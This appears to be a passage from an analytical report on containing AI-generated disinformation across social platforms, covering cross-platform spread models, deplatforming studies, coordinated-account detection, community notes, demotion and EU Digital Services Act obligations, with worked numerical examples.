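Network scientists call a set of connected platforms a multilayer network. Each platform is a layer, and extra links connect accounts that belong to the same person. De Domenico and colleagues showed in *Nature Communications* in 2015 that ignoring the layers, or merging them into one network, can misidentify the most central nodes. One way to rank accounts across the layers is eigenvector centrality, which Pei and colleagues describe for single networks. Every account starts with the same score, and the scores pass along the links until they settle. They warn that scores can pile up on a few hubs, because each hub's neighbours keep passing its score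 back. In a multilayer network, an account that connects a large platform to a small one could therefore rank below the large platform's hubs, even if it matters more to the campaign's spread. A bigger problem is that platforms don't normally tell one another which accounts have the same owner, so the links between layers are hard to map.

Accounts that bridge platforms in real data can have sizable audiences. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, looked for accounts on X, Telegram and Facebook that shared unusually similar sets of web links in May and June 2024. The Telegram channels that connected a coordinated group there to the main cross-platform group had up to 24,000 subscribers, and the X account in the same role had 32,000 followers. But the study classed these accounts as bridges because their links resembled those on another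 platform, without observing them carry anything across.

### Routes between platforms

*Online hate network spreads malicious COVID-19 content* (Velásquez, Leahy and colleagues, 2021) mapped the links between 1,245 communities that posted hate speech on Facebook, Instagram, the Russian network VKontakte, Telegram, Gab and 4Chan. These communities published 29.8 million posts between June 2019 and March 2020. About 41 per cent of the cross-platform links ran from VKontakte to Telegram. Facebook automatically blocked links to 4Chan, but its users could link to a VKontakte group that linked to 4Chan. A platform that blocks links to another may therefore also have to watch for indirect links through a third platform.

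Many of these groups kept a page on a mainstream platform, stayed just within its rules, and invited trusted followers to Telegram or Gab. Such a page is a bridge between platforms, but moderators may have no grounds for removing it.

Only 341 of the communities on the map, or 27 per cent, belonged to its largest connected piece. A link shows that people could have followed a route, but not that they did.

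Xu, Hui and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing the Spread of Online Harms*, built a model in which such links come and go. Its nodes are communities, such as Facebook pages, rather than single accounts. Communities join into clusters, moderators break up whole clusters, and an item can pass only between communities that are in the same cluster at the time. It can spread widely if

R = (N − 1) × P × β / γ

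is above 1. N is the number of communities, P is the chance that two of them are in the same cluster, β is the chance of passing the item on in each round, and γ is the chance of losing interest in it. Moderators lower P by breaking up clusters, which works however appealing the item is.

For one set of values that Xu and colleagues used, R is 1.28 when communities link across platforms as readily as within them. If cross-platform linking becomes five times rarer and the communities are split evenly between two platforms, R falls to 0.77. With the same drop in linking but 90 per cent of the communities on one platform, R falls only to 1.09, because most links were already within that platform. Isolating a small fringe site would therefore do little, at least in a model that treats all communities alike.

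In these simulations, items also disappear from one platform, survive on another and then return to the first. Velásquez and colleagues argue that this also happens in practice, but their evidence mainly shows that routes between platforms exist.

*Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2023) applies related mathematics to AI-run activity, using a map of communities on 13 platforms with about a billion members. It compares containment, which breaks the links between hostile communities, with removal, which bans the communities themselves. Each side's strength is its number of communities, and the moderators' side can include friendly communities.

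Containment succeeds in the model if the moderators are even slightly stronger than the other side, because big clusters become rare. When the two sides are equally strong, there is one cluster 100 times the size of a small one for about every 46,000 small ones. When the moderators are 2.4 times as strong, there is one for every million. Removal is harder because breaking up big clusters leaves small ones that moderators are less likely to notice, so making the moderators stronger can at first make removal take longer.

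This is a reason to consider cutting connections before trying to ban everybody. But it is a poor guide to what any one company can achieve, because the model's moderators can act on all 13 platforms and no real body can do that. Johnson and colleagues also point out that EU rules concentrate on very large platforms, while the smaller platforms on their map were numerous and densely linked.

An early version of *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields* forecast almost daily AI attacks by early 2024, and the published version moved this to the middle of that year. Because there was no record of AI attacks, the forecast used timings from cyberattacks and algorithmic trading. It is hard to check. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported in about 20 months, or roughly two a month, but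 that count includes scams and hacking and covers only what the company itself caught.

### Where people go after a ban

Removals can push people from one platform to another, which changes several numbers in the table at once. If A cuts its ratio to 0.6 but its keenest sharers move to B and raise B's ratio to 0.9, R is 1.09 instead of 1.02, and most of the gain is lost. If the people who move also lose contact with people on A, and the crossing ratios fall to 0.1, R is 0.93. A ban therefore works much better when those who leave have few ways of reaching the people who stay.

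*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of relationships, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, which supported President Trump, from posting. The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each intervention, fitted a trend to each period, and measured the jump between the two trends.

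| Change at the move, relative to the earlier average | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
| Active users per day | −65% | −116% |
| Newcomers per day | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

Falls can exceed 100 per cent because they are measured against r/Incels' earlier average. The community had grown well above that average by the time of the ban, so it could lose more than the average and still have members.

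The bans mostly filtered out casual members, which raised the number of posts per user even though the committed members who remained were posting less. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared posting before and after the move for 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels who had kept their usernames. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and their posting typically fell, by 43 and 31 per cent respectively. The most active 25 per cent posted about a quarter as much as before.

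Posts from the r/The_Donald community became more toxic after the move. Among matched users who had written toxic posts both before and after it, the share of posts that Google's Perspective software scored as toxic rose by about 32 per cent. The corresponding change for r/Incels was not statistically significant.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether a smaller but more toxic community is an improvement. With 55 per cent fewer posts, each remaining post would have to do about 2.2 times as much harm to leave the total unchanged, and the measured rise in toxicity is well short of that. But toxicity is a poor measure of harm, because a polite post can contain a dangerous lie, and a few people planning violence can matter more than thousands of insults.

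The counts also cover only one destination for each community. Some members of r/Incels, for example, reportedly moved to another Reddit forum, so the decline across the whole web was probably smaller than the table shows.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* largely avoids this problem by tracking what people visited. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a network popular with the American far right, on 11 January 2021, and it stayed down until 25 February. The data came from 112,705 Americans paid to have tracking software on their computers or phones. The researchers compared people who had used Parler in December with similar people who had used other fringe sites, 996 in all. The shutdown raised Parler users' chance of visiting another fringe site on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total use of fringe sites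 did not fall significantly.

The two studies had different results, but they also measured different groups. The Parler data include people who only read, while the Reddit study counted people who posted. The Parler shutdown also cut off everybody at once, when political interest was intense and several close substitutes were available. By contrast, a banned individual has to persuade each follower to move.

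That may be why results for individuals are more encouraging on audience than on behaviour. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that influencers received less overall attention online after being deplatformed. By contrast, *No Easy Way Out* (2023) lists studies in which people became more active or more toxic after bans, including users who moved to the fringe networks Gab and Gettr after Twitter banned them. But according to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, members of two other banned Reddit communities were generally less active on their new site, Voat.

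Bans can also create links between platforms. The study of influencers cites research in which deplatforming produced "dual-citizen" users, who were active on both mainstream and fringe platforms. These users can carry material back to the platform that removed it.

How much of this applies to AI-generated disinformation depends on who is behind it. The communities in these studies had members who knew one another and wanted to stay together. A campaign of AI-run accounts has no such community to move, and it may already be posting on every platform. A ban mainly cuts it off from its audience on one of them. That loss is serious if the campaign is aimed at voters who would never join Gab, but minor if it only wants to recruit a few hundred committed supporters.

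### Following a campaign across platforms

Schroeder and colleagues define an AI swarm as able to operate on several platforms, and some recent campaigns may have come close to that. In July 2024, American authorities exposed a Russian network of nearly 1,000 fake accounts with AI-generated portraits and life stories. *AI-driven disinformation* places the accounts on X "and potentially other platforms", so it is unclear whether the campaign ran on more than one.

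Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, had more success by starting from web links. They found 34 accounts on X that shared suspiciously similar links about the US election. The accounts promoted a YouTube channel and several mock news sites, four of which were copies of one another. Four of the accounts posted AI-generated images, such as one of Donald Trump with a lion. These images are closer to propaganda posters than to forged photographs.

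By 25 October 2024, no company had acted on more than its own part of the campaign. X had suspended eight of the accounts and restricted two. The mock sites in the accounts' posts had gone offline, but the YouTube channel was still running and had drawn more than 30,000 engagements.

Cinus and colleagues applied a similar method to three platforms at once and found 764 coordinated accounts on X, 233 on Telegram and 25 on Facebook. Most of the cross-platform connections were between X and Telegram, while the Facebook accounts were largely separate. About 1 per cent of the Telegram channels observed were coordinated, but they posted nearly half of the links to Russian state-affiliated media. Coordinated accounts used AI-generated text more than other accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook and about as much on X, so AI-generated text would be a poor way to recognise them.

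Sixteen of the Facebook accounts belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning news network, and the researchers found essentially nothing misleading in their posts. The accounts' similar behaviour correctly showed that they were connected, but not that they were deceiving anyone.

The larger weakness is that this method can follow only copied links across platforms. Cinus and colleagues compared wording only within each platform, because Telegram messages and tweets differ too much in form, and they did not examine images or video. Their method could not connect a campaign's posts across platforms if each platform got its own version of a claim, with no link. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated Telegram for testing detection methods, notes that language models make it easy to avoid identical posts.

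Some signs of coordination carry over between platforms. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) used several indicators that had worked on other platforms to find clusters of accounts that posted near-identical videos with AI-generated voiceovers. Other indicators failed on TikTok, probably because ordinary users there constantly reuse one another's material. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts.

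None of these studies measured how often an AI-generated item crosses from one platform to another and is reshared there. The crossing ratio of 0.3 is a guess, and the real figure could be low enough that each platform could safely ignore the others. At a ratio of 0.1, for example, R would be 0.9.

### What platforms could share

Platforms could estimate that ratio by pooling data. The easiest data to exchange is a digital fingerprint of an image or video, which lets another platform recognise a copy even after small edits. But the fingerprint will not match a newly generated picture that makes the same claim. Lists of web addresses have a similar limit, because a campaign can put the same articles on a new site, as the operators of the four identical sites had done.

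Account details, such as phone numbers and internet addresses, would be the most direct way to find bridges, but they are also the most sensitive because matching them can reveal who is behind an anonymous account. Public usernames are safer to compare but less useful. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could match only about 20 per cent of the users of r/The_Donald's new site and 13 per cent of those on the r/Incels site, even though those people had no reason to hide. A campaign's accounts would be harder to match because it would choose different names.

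Sharing information about accounts between platforms also spreads mistakes. If Facebook had put The Young Turks on a common blocklist, the news network could have lost its accounts everywhere. A warning from another platform is a good reason to look at an account, but each platform should make its own decision. Schroeder and colleagues suggest combining anonymous feedback from users into a public early-warning system, which would share less personal information.

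Companies have commercial reasons not to cooperate, and they answer to different laws. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which companies work together against extremist material, is a partial model, but Velásquez and colleagues note that removing such material across several sites remains unsolved. Platforms that attracted users by promising less moderation are unlikely to join. Velásquez and colleagues therefore propose that pairs of mainstream platforms estimate the number of indirect routes between them, and that each concentrate its moderators on material passing through. This would lengthen the routes and give moderators more chances to catch an item, without the platforms exchanging user data. The proposal is so far only mathematical.

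Outside researchers are losing the means to study several platforms without the companies' cooperation. Cinus and colleagues collected their Facebook data through CrowdTangle, which has since closed. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but not from small ones. Tracking volunteers' devices avoids the need for the companies' permission, but it takes an enormous panel. The Parler study had a panel of 112,705 people, of whom only 344 were in the group of Parler users it analysed. Even a panel that large would contain hardly anyone who had seen a typical influence campaign.

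Private messages are even harder to follow. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that if the communities they studied had scattered into private Telegram channels, following them would have raised further technical and ethical problems. Schroeder and colleagues expect distrust of AI-generated content to drive more people into closed groups. They see risks in this but also advantages, because such groups can have better norms and more context.

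A private messenger can keep an item spreading without anyone on the public platforms knowing why. Suppose each sharer on platform A or B produces 0.8 new sharers on the same platform and 0.1 on the other. The data A and B could pool would give an R of 0.9, which implies that the item will die out. But suppose each of these sharers also produces 0.2 new sharers on a messenger, and each sharer on the messenger produces 0.7 more there and 0.2 on each public platform. R for all three is then 1.1, so the item keeps spreading.

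The company that runs an encrypted messenger can't read the messages, but it can limit how many chats a user can forward a message to, as WhatsApp does. If such a limit halved the messenger's own ratio to 0.35, R would fall to 1.02. The limit would also slow accurate messages, but nobody would have to read private conversations or decide which accounts to remove.

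## How should a platform choose which accounts to act on?

A ranking puts accounts in order, but a platform also needs to estimate how much it would gain by acting on an account and what its users would lose. The gain depends on three numbers:

misleading views averted = M × p × (1 − s)

M is the number of views the account's misleading posts would otherwise get over the next month, which the platform can predict from past views. p is the probability that the platform has identified the account correctly, and s is the share of the lost views that other accounts would replace. The loss is the number of views that the account's other, lawful posts would have had.

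Suppose a commentator's misleading posts get 2 million views a month and their other posts get 18 million. If the platform suspends the account, similar commentators will replace 60 per cent of the misleading views. A campaign also runs 500 synthetic accounts whose misleading posts get 1 million views in total, and it can replace 90 per cent of those views. Assume the platform has identified everyone correctly, so p is 1.

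Suspending the commentator prevents 0.8 million misleading views but also loses 18 million other views, or 22.5 for each misleading view prevented. Suspending the synthetic accounts prevents only 0.1 million misleading views but removes almost no lawful speech. Suspending the commentator may be justified if the misleading posts tell diabetics to stop taking insulin, but it is hard to defend if they exaggerate the size of a crowd.

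The result depends heavily on s, the hardest number to estimate. If other commentators would replace 95 per cent of the misleading views, suspending this one averts 0.1 million, no more than suspending the synthetic accounts. If the platform instead removes the whole campaign at once and keeps removing its new accounts, s for the synthetic accounts might fall to 50 per cent, and removing them would avert 0.5 million views. A platform could estimate s from its own data by staggering suspensions.

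Errors change the second case most. If one in five of the "synthetic" accounts belongs to a real person and the misleading views are spread evenly across the accounts, the platform averts 80,000 misleading views and wrongly suspends 100 people, or one person for every 800 views averted.

### Combining several measures

Suspension is only one of the available actions. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, compared several by simulation, using 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation about the 2020 US election. Their model resembles an epidemic model without a network. In each five-minute step,

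expected posts = exp(α + β × v)

v = (previous v × decay) + log(total followers of the accounts that have just posted)

Here v is "virality", which rises when accounts with many followers discuss a false story and fades as people lose interest. The researchers fitted α, β and the decay to each burst, then reran it with different measures in place.

| Simulated measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
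| Remove every post about the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove every post about the story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompt users to think, reducing sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

The first three results assume that the platform acts on every false story, which no platform could do. The modest combination is more realistic. It slows 5 per cent of stories after two hours and removes a fifth of those after four hours. It also uses prompts that cut sharing by 10 per cent, bans that Twitter had already imposed, and a three-strikes rule for accounts that are verified or have over 100,000 followers. Because it slows so few stories, most of its effect must come from the prompts and bans.

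These are results from a model, and the percentages in the table are not directly comparable. Virality is calculated using logarithms, so cutting it by 10 per cent is drastic. In the simplest case, where posts are proportional to followers and nothing carries over from earlier steps, the cut has the same effect as shrinking an audience of 1 million to about 250,000. A 10 per cent prompt shrinks it only to 900,000. A platform therefore shouldn't expect a slight change to its feed to reduce misinformation by 45 per cent.

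The simulation of bans has a different weakness because it removes accounts without letting anyone take their place, which sets s to zero. Even with that assumption, the estimated effect of banning verified accounts ranges from 2 to 23 per cent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that they could not test the model experimentally and that Twitter may already have been using some of the measures.

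*Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks* also favours combining measures. In its simulations of responses to the false claim that 5G masts were linked to the coronavirus, fact-checking worked well early on, while deleting tweets worked moderately well and depended less on timing.

### What fact-checking notes change

A newer study, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025), tracked 40,078 real posts on X for which somebody had proposed a Community Note between March and June 2023. A note became visible on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the study combined posts without a visible note into a comparison whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same path until the note appeared. It then estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post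 and its comparison afterwards.

| | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because most of the activity came before the note. Notes that appeared within 12 hours reduced a post's total reposts by 24.9 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for notes that took more than 47 hours. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites a study in which notes took about 24 hours on average, although 99.3 per cent of misleading posts had drawn a debunking reply within two hours. A platform could use those replies to decide which posts its reviewers check first, as long as it allowed for groups that falsely "debunk" their opponents.

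Cascades with a note also had shorter chains of resharing than comparison cascades that had grown by the same amount, but they were just as broad. Slaughter and colleagues take this to mean that notes have less influence on an author's own followers than on people further away. If so, notes are weakest against a broadcast from a celebrity, which is how most large cascades of images and videos spread. But notes warning of altered media were among those associated with the largest effects, which is encouraging for efforts to limit deepfakes.

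The accounts that a targeting policy is aimed at respond worst to correction. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. There was no change on average, but the quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand then posted 10.2 per cent more. There was weaker evidence that their misleading posts rose by 8.3 per cent.

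That increase could cancel out the benefit of the notes. If an account makes 8.3 per cent more misleading posts, and each one gets a note that reduces its views by 5.5 per cent, total misleading views still rise by about 2 per cent. The two figures come from different samples, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that notes alone won't contain a superspreader.

### Demoting posts instead of accounts

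Demotion is a middle option between a note and a suspension. Suppose half of the commentator's views come from recommendations, and the platform stops recommending some or all of the commentator's posts but still shows them to followers. The table compares the options, assuming in every case that other accounts replace 60 per cent of the views that the commentator's misleading posts lose.

| Action | Misleading views averted | Other views lost |
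|---|---|---|
| Suspend the commentator | 800,000 | 18 million |
| Stop recommending all the commentator's posts | 400,000 | 9 million |
| Stop recommending only the misleading posts | 400,000 | None |
| Add a note to every misleading post | 44,000 | None |
| Suspend the 500 synthetic accounts | 100,000 | Almost none |

Demoting only the misleading posts achieves half as much as suspension, without affecting the other 18 million views. But reviewers have to recognise each misleading post before most people have seen it. If they catch half of them in time, the gain falls to 200,000, which is still twice the gain from suspending the synthetic accounts.

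Removing copies of a known fake also leaves the rest of an account alone and needs only one decision per item. But it misses new versions, and the simulated removals show that its effect depends on how early the platform acts.

Limits on resharing don't require a platform to judge individual posts, so they also affect accurate ones. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Guess and colleagues reported an experiment in which consenting Facebook users saw no reshared posts in their feeds during the 2020 US election. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but also knew less about the news. A limit on only the heaviest sharers, like the daily cap that Grinberg and colleagues simulated, should do less damage.

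### Current rules for undisclosed AI content

Meta now uses demotion in much the same way, but its new rule depends on whether a creator has disclosed the use of AI. On 2 December 2026, it announced that Facebook and Instagram would stop recommending unlabeled realistic AI-generated posts. Creators receive a notice and can restore a post's eligibility by adding a label or asking for a review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). If they repeatedly fail to label such posts, the restrictions apply to their whole profile or Page. Instagram had announced a similar penalty for AI-generated influencers in August (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*).

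Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that cartoons and minor edits are exempt, and that a label does not itself reduce a post's reach. A campaign that labels its fake videos can therefore still have them recommended, unless they break another rule. A photographer whose genuine picture Meta has mistaken for AI may find it quicker to add a false label than to wait for a review. Such mistakes are likely, because detectors performed poorly on images from X.

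The rule starts with the mildest action and makes errors easy to reverse. Its effect will depend on enforcement. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) is doubtful about enforcement, citing the fake veterans and faith healers already common on Meta's platforms.

Meta rarely removes a post just because it is deceptive. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that one misleading AI-generated post should have had a "High Risk AI" label, but agreed that it did not meet the threshold for removal, a risk of imminent physical harm or violence. The Board also told Meta to do more about networks of abusive accounts. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) describes Meta's broader move from removing such content to labelling it and leaving users to judge.

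X has tried withholding money. From 3 March 2026, creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it lost their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and a second violation made the loss permanent. The rule covered only creators in the payment programme, and X relied on Community Notes and hidden data in the files to find violations, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. Offenders could still post, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* points out.

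Losing that income should discourage people who post fakes for money, without reducing views of lawful posts, but it gives a state-backed campaign little reason to stop. Pavithran's *New rules revealed* reports that X has since replaced the programme with one that rewards original posts and has stricter rules on AI and conflict. No good public measurement shows what the March rule achieved.

X is also testing automatic labels that explain why its software flagged a post. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests that users may be less likely to reshare labelled posts. This prediction is plausible, but the closest measurements come from notes on altered media, which told readers that a post was misleading as well as how it was made.

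### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the EU, a platform must also be able to justify its choice. The Digital Services Act sets conditions for acting on disinformation, although it does not ban disinformation or require platforms to remove lawful falsehoods.

A service must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons whenever it removes or demotes a post, suspends an account or stops payments because of illegal content or a breach of its own rules. The statement must set out the facts, the rule, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. An exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content covers much ordinary spam but would not obviously cover a political campaign.

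This requirement rules out some of the methods that network scientists recommend, such as targeting accounts that link two communities, because linking communities breaks no rule. A platform can, however, tell a user that six of their posts were misleading and that other people reshared each of them at least six times. Kramer and colleagues make a related argument for simple measures such as the h-index, because a decision to suspend a person should rest on a method people can understand.

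Except for small companies, platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and may not settle those complaints by automation alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, whose ruling isn't binding, or to court. Appeals correct some mistakes, but a user who regains an account a month after an election has still lost the chance to reach their audience before the vote.

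Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to elections, public health and freedom of expression, and take proportionate measures against them. The assessment must cover manipulation through fake or automated accounts. These platforms therefore have to examine both the harm from leaving a campaign alone and the harm from suspending too many people.

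### Errors, political bias and prominent people

Kramer and colleagues argue that platforms can suspend bots permanently without side effects because bots, unlike people, have no right to free expression. That is reasonable once a platform knows which accounts are bots. Until then, it should require more evidence for heavier penalties. A doubtful case might justify no longer recommending an account, but not deleting ten years of somebody's posts.

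DeVerna and colleagues found that most of what a typical superspreader shares is not misinformation. They add that some bad actors may deliberately post harmless material to hide their activity. A campaign could exploit the decision calculation in the same way, by filling its accounts with cat videos so that the platform appears to lose many lawful views by suspending them. The platform can avoid this by not counting those views as a loss when it has good evidence that an account is fake.

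Even a neutral rule can affect one political side more than the other. Of the 69 strongly partisan superspreaders that DeVerna and colleagues found still active on Twitter, 63 were conservative. Suspending all 69 wouldn't have proved bias, because the accounts qualified through their records, but many people would have seen it as proof. However, the records depend on a list of low-credibility sites, and a bias in that list would produce the same imbalance.

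A better test is whether accounts with similar records receive similar penalties. Reviewers can also judge posts without seeing who wrote them, and outside researchers can check a sample of the decisions. Community Notes reduce the problem by requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree, but this makes notes slower to appear and leaves more posts without one. Slaughter and colleagues found no sign that notes work less well on right-leaning posts, where reposts fell by 55 per cent after a note, compared with 42 per cent on left-leaning posts.

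Prominent people pose a different problem. Twitter seldom suspended verified superspreaders, and asking them to label their posts may not work either. Indicator's *X and Trump admin decide fact checking is good actually* describes how the businessman Grant Cardone shared an AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored an invitation from X's head of product to label it. A platform can instead demote individual posts without suspending the account. Because the audience is so large, demoting a single post can prevent more misleading views than suspending hundreds of small accounts, and it is easier to defend.

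### Is the concern overstated?

Some researchers question whether misinformation does enough harm to justify this effort. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Budak and colleagues argued that most people see little false content and that exposure is concentrated among a small group who already want it. AI-generated fakes may matter even less. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model to rate misleading posts, and the AI-generated ones were rated less believable and less harmful than the others.

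The objection is a good reason not to treat all views as equal. A million views by committed believers may have less effect than 10,000 views by people deciding whether to accept a cancer treatment. A platform can weight each view of misleading content by its likely harm, although someone has to choose the weights. Even if the average effect is small, rare cases may still do serious damage, and a platform should spend its reviewers' time on those. Disbelief is only partial protection, since Slaughter and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to agree with it later, even if they doubted it at first.

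Fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation can all make people warier of accurate information too. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested all three in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, reported in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. Demotion may avoid that effect because readers see no warning. But they also can't tell that the platform has made a judgement, so in practice only the author can challenge it.
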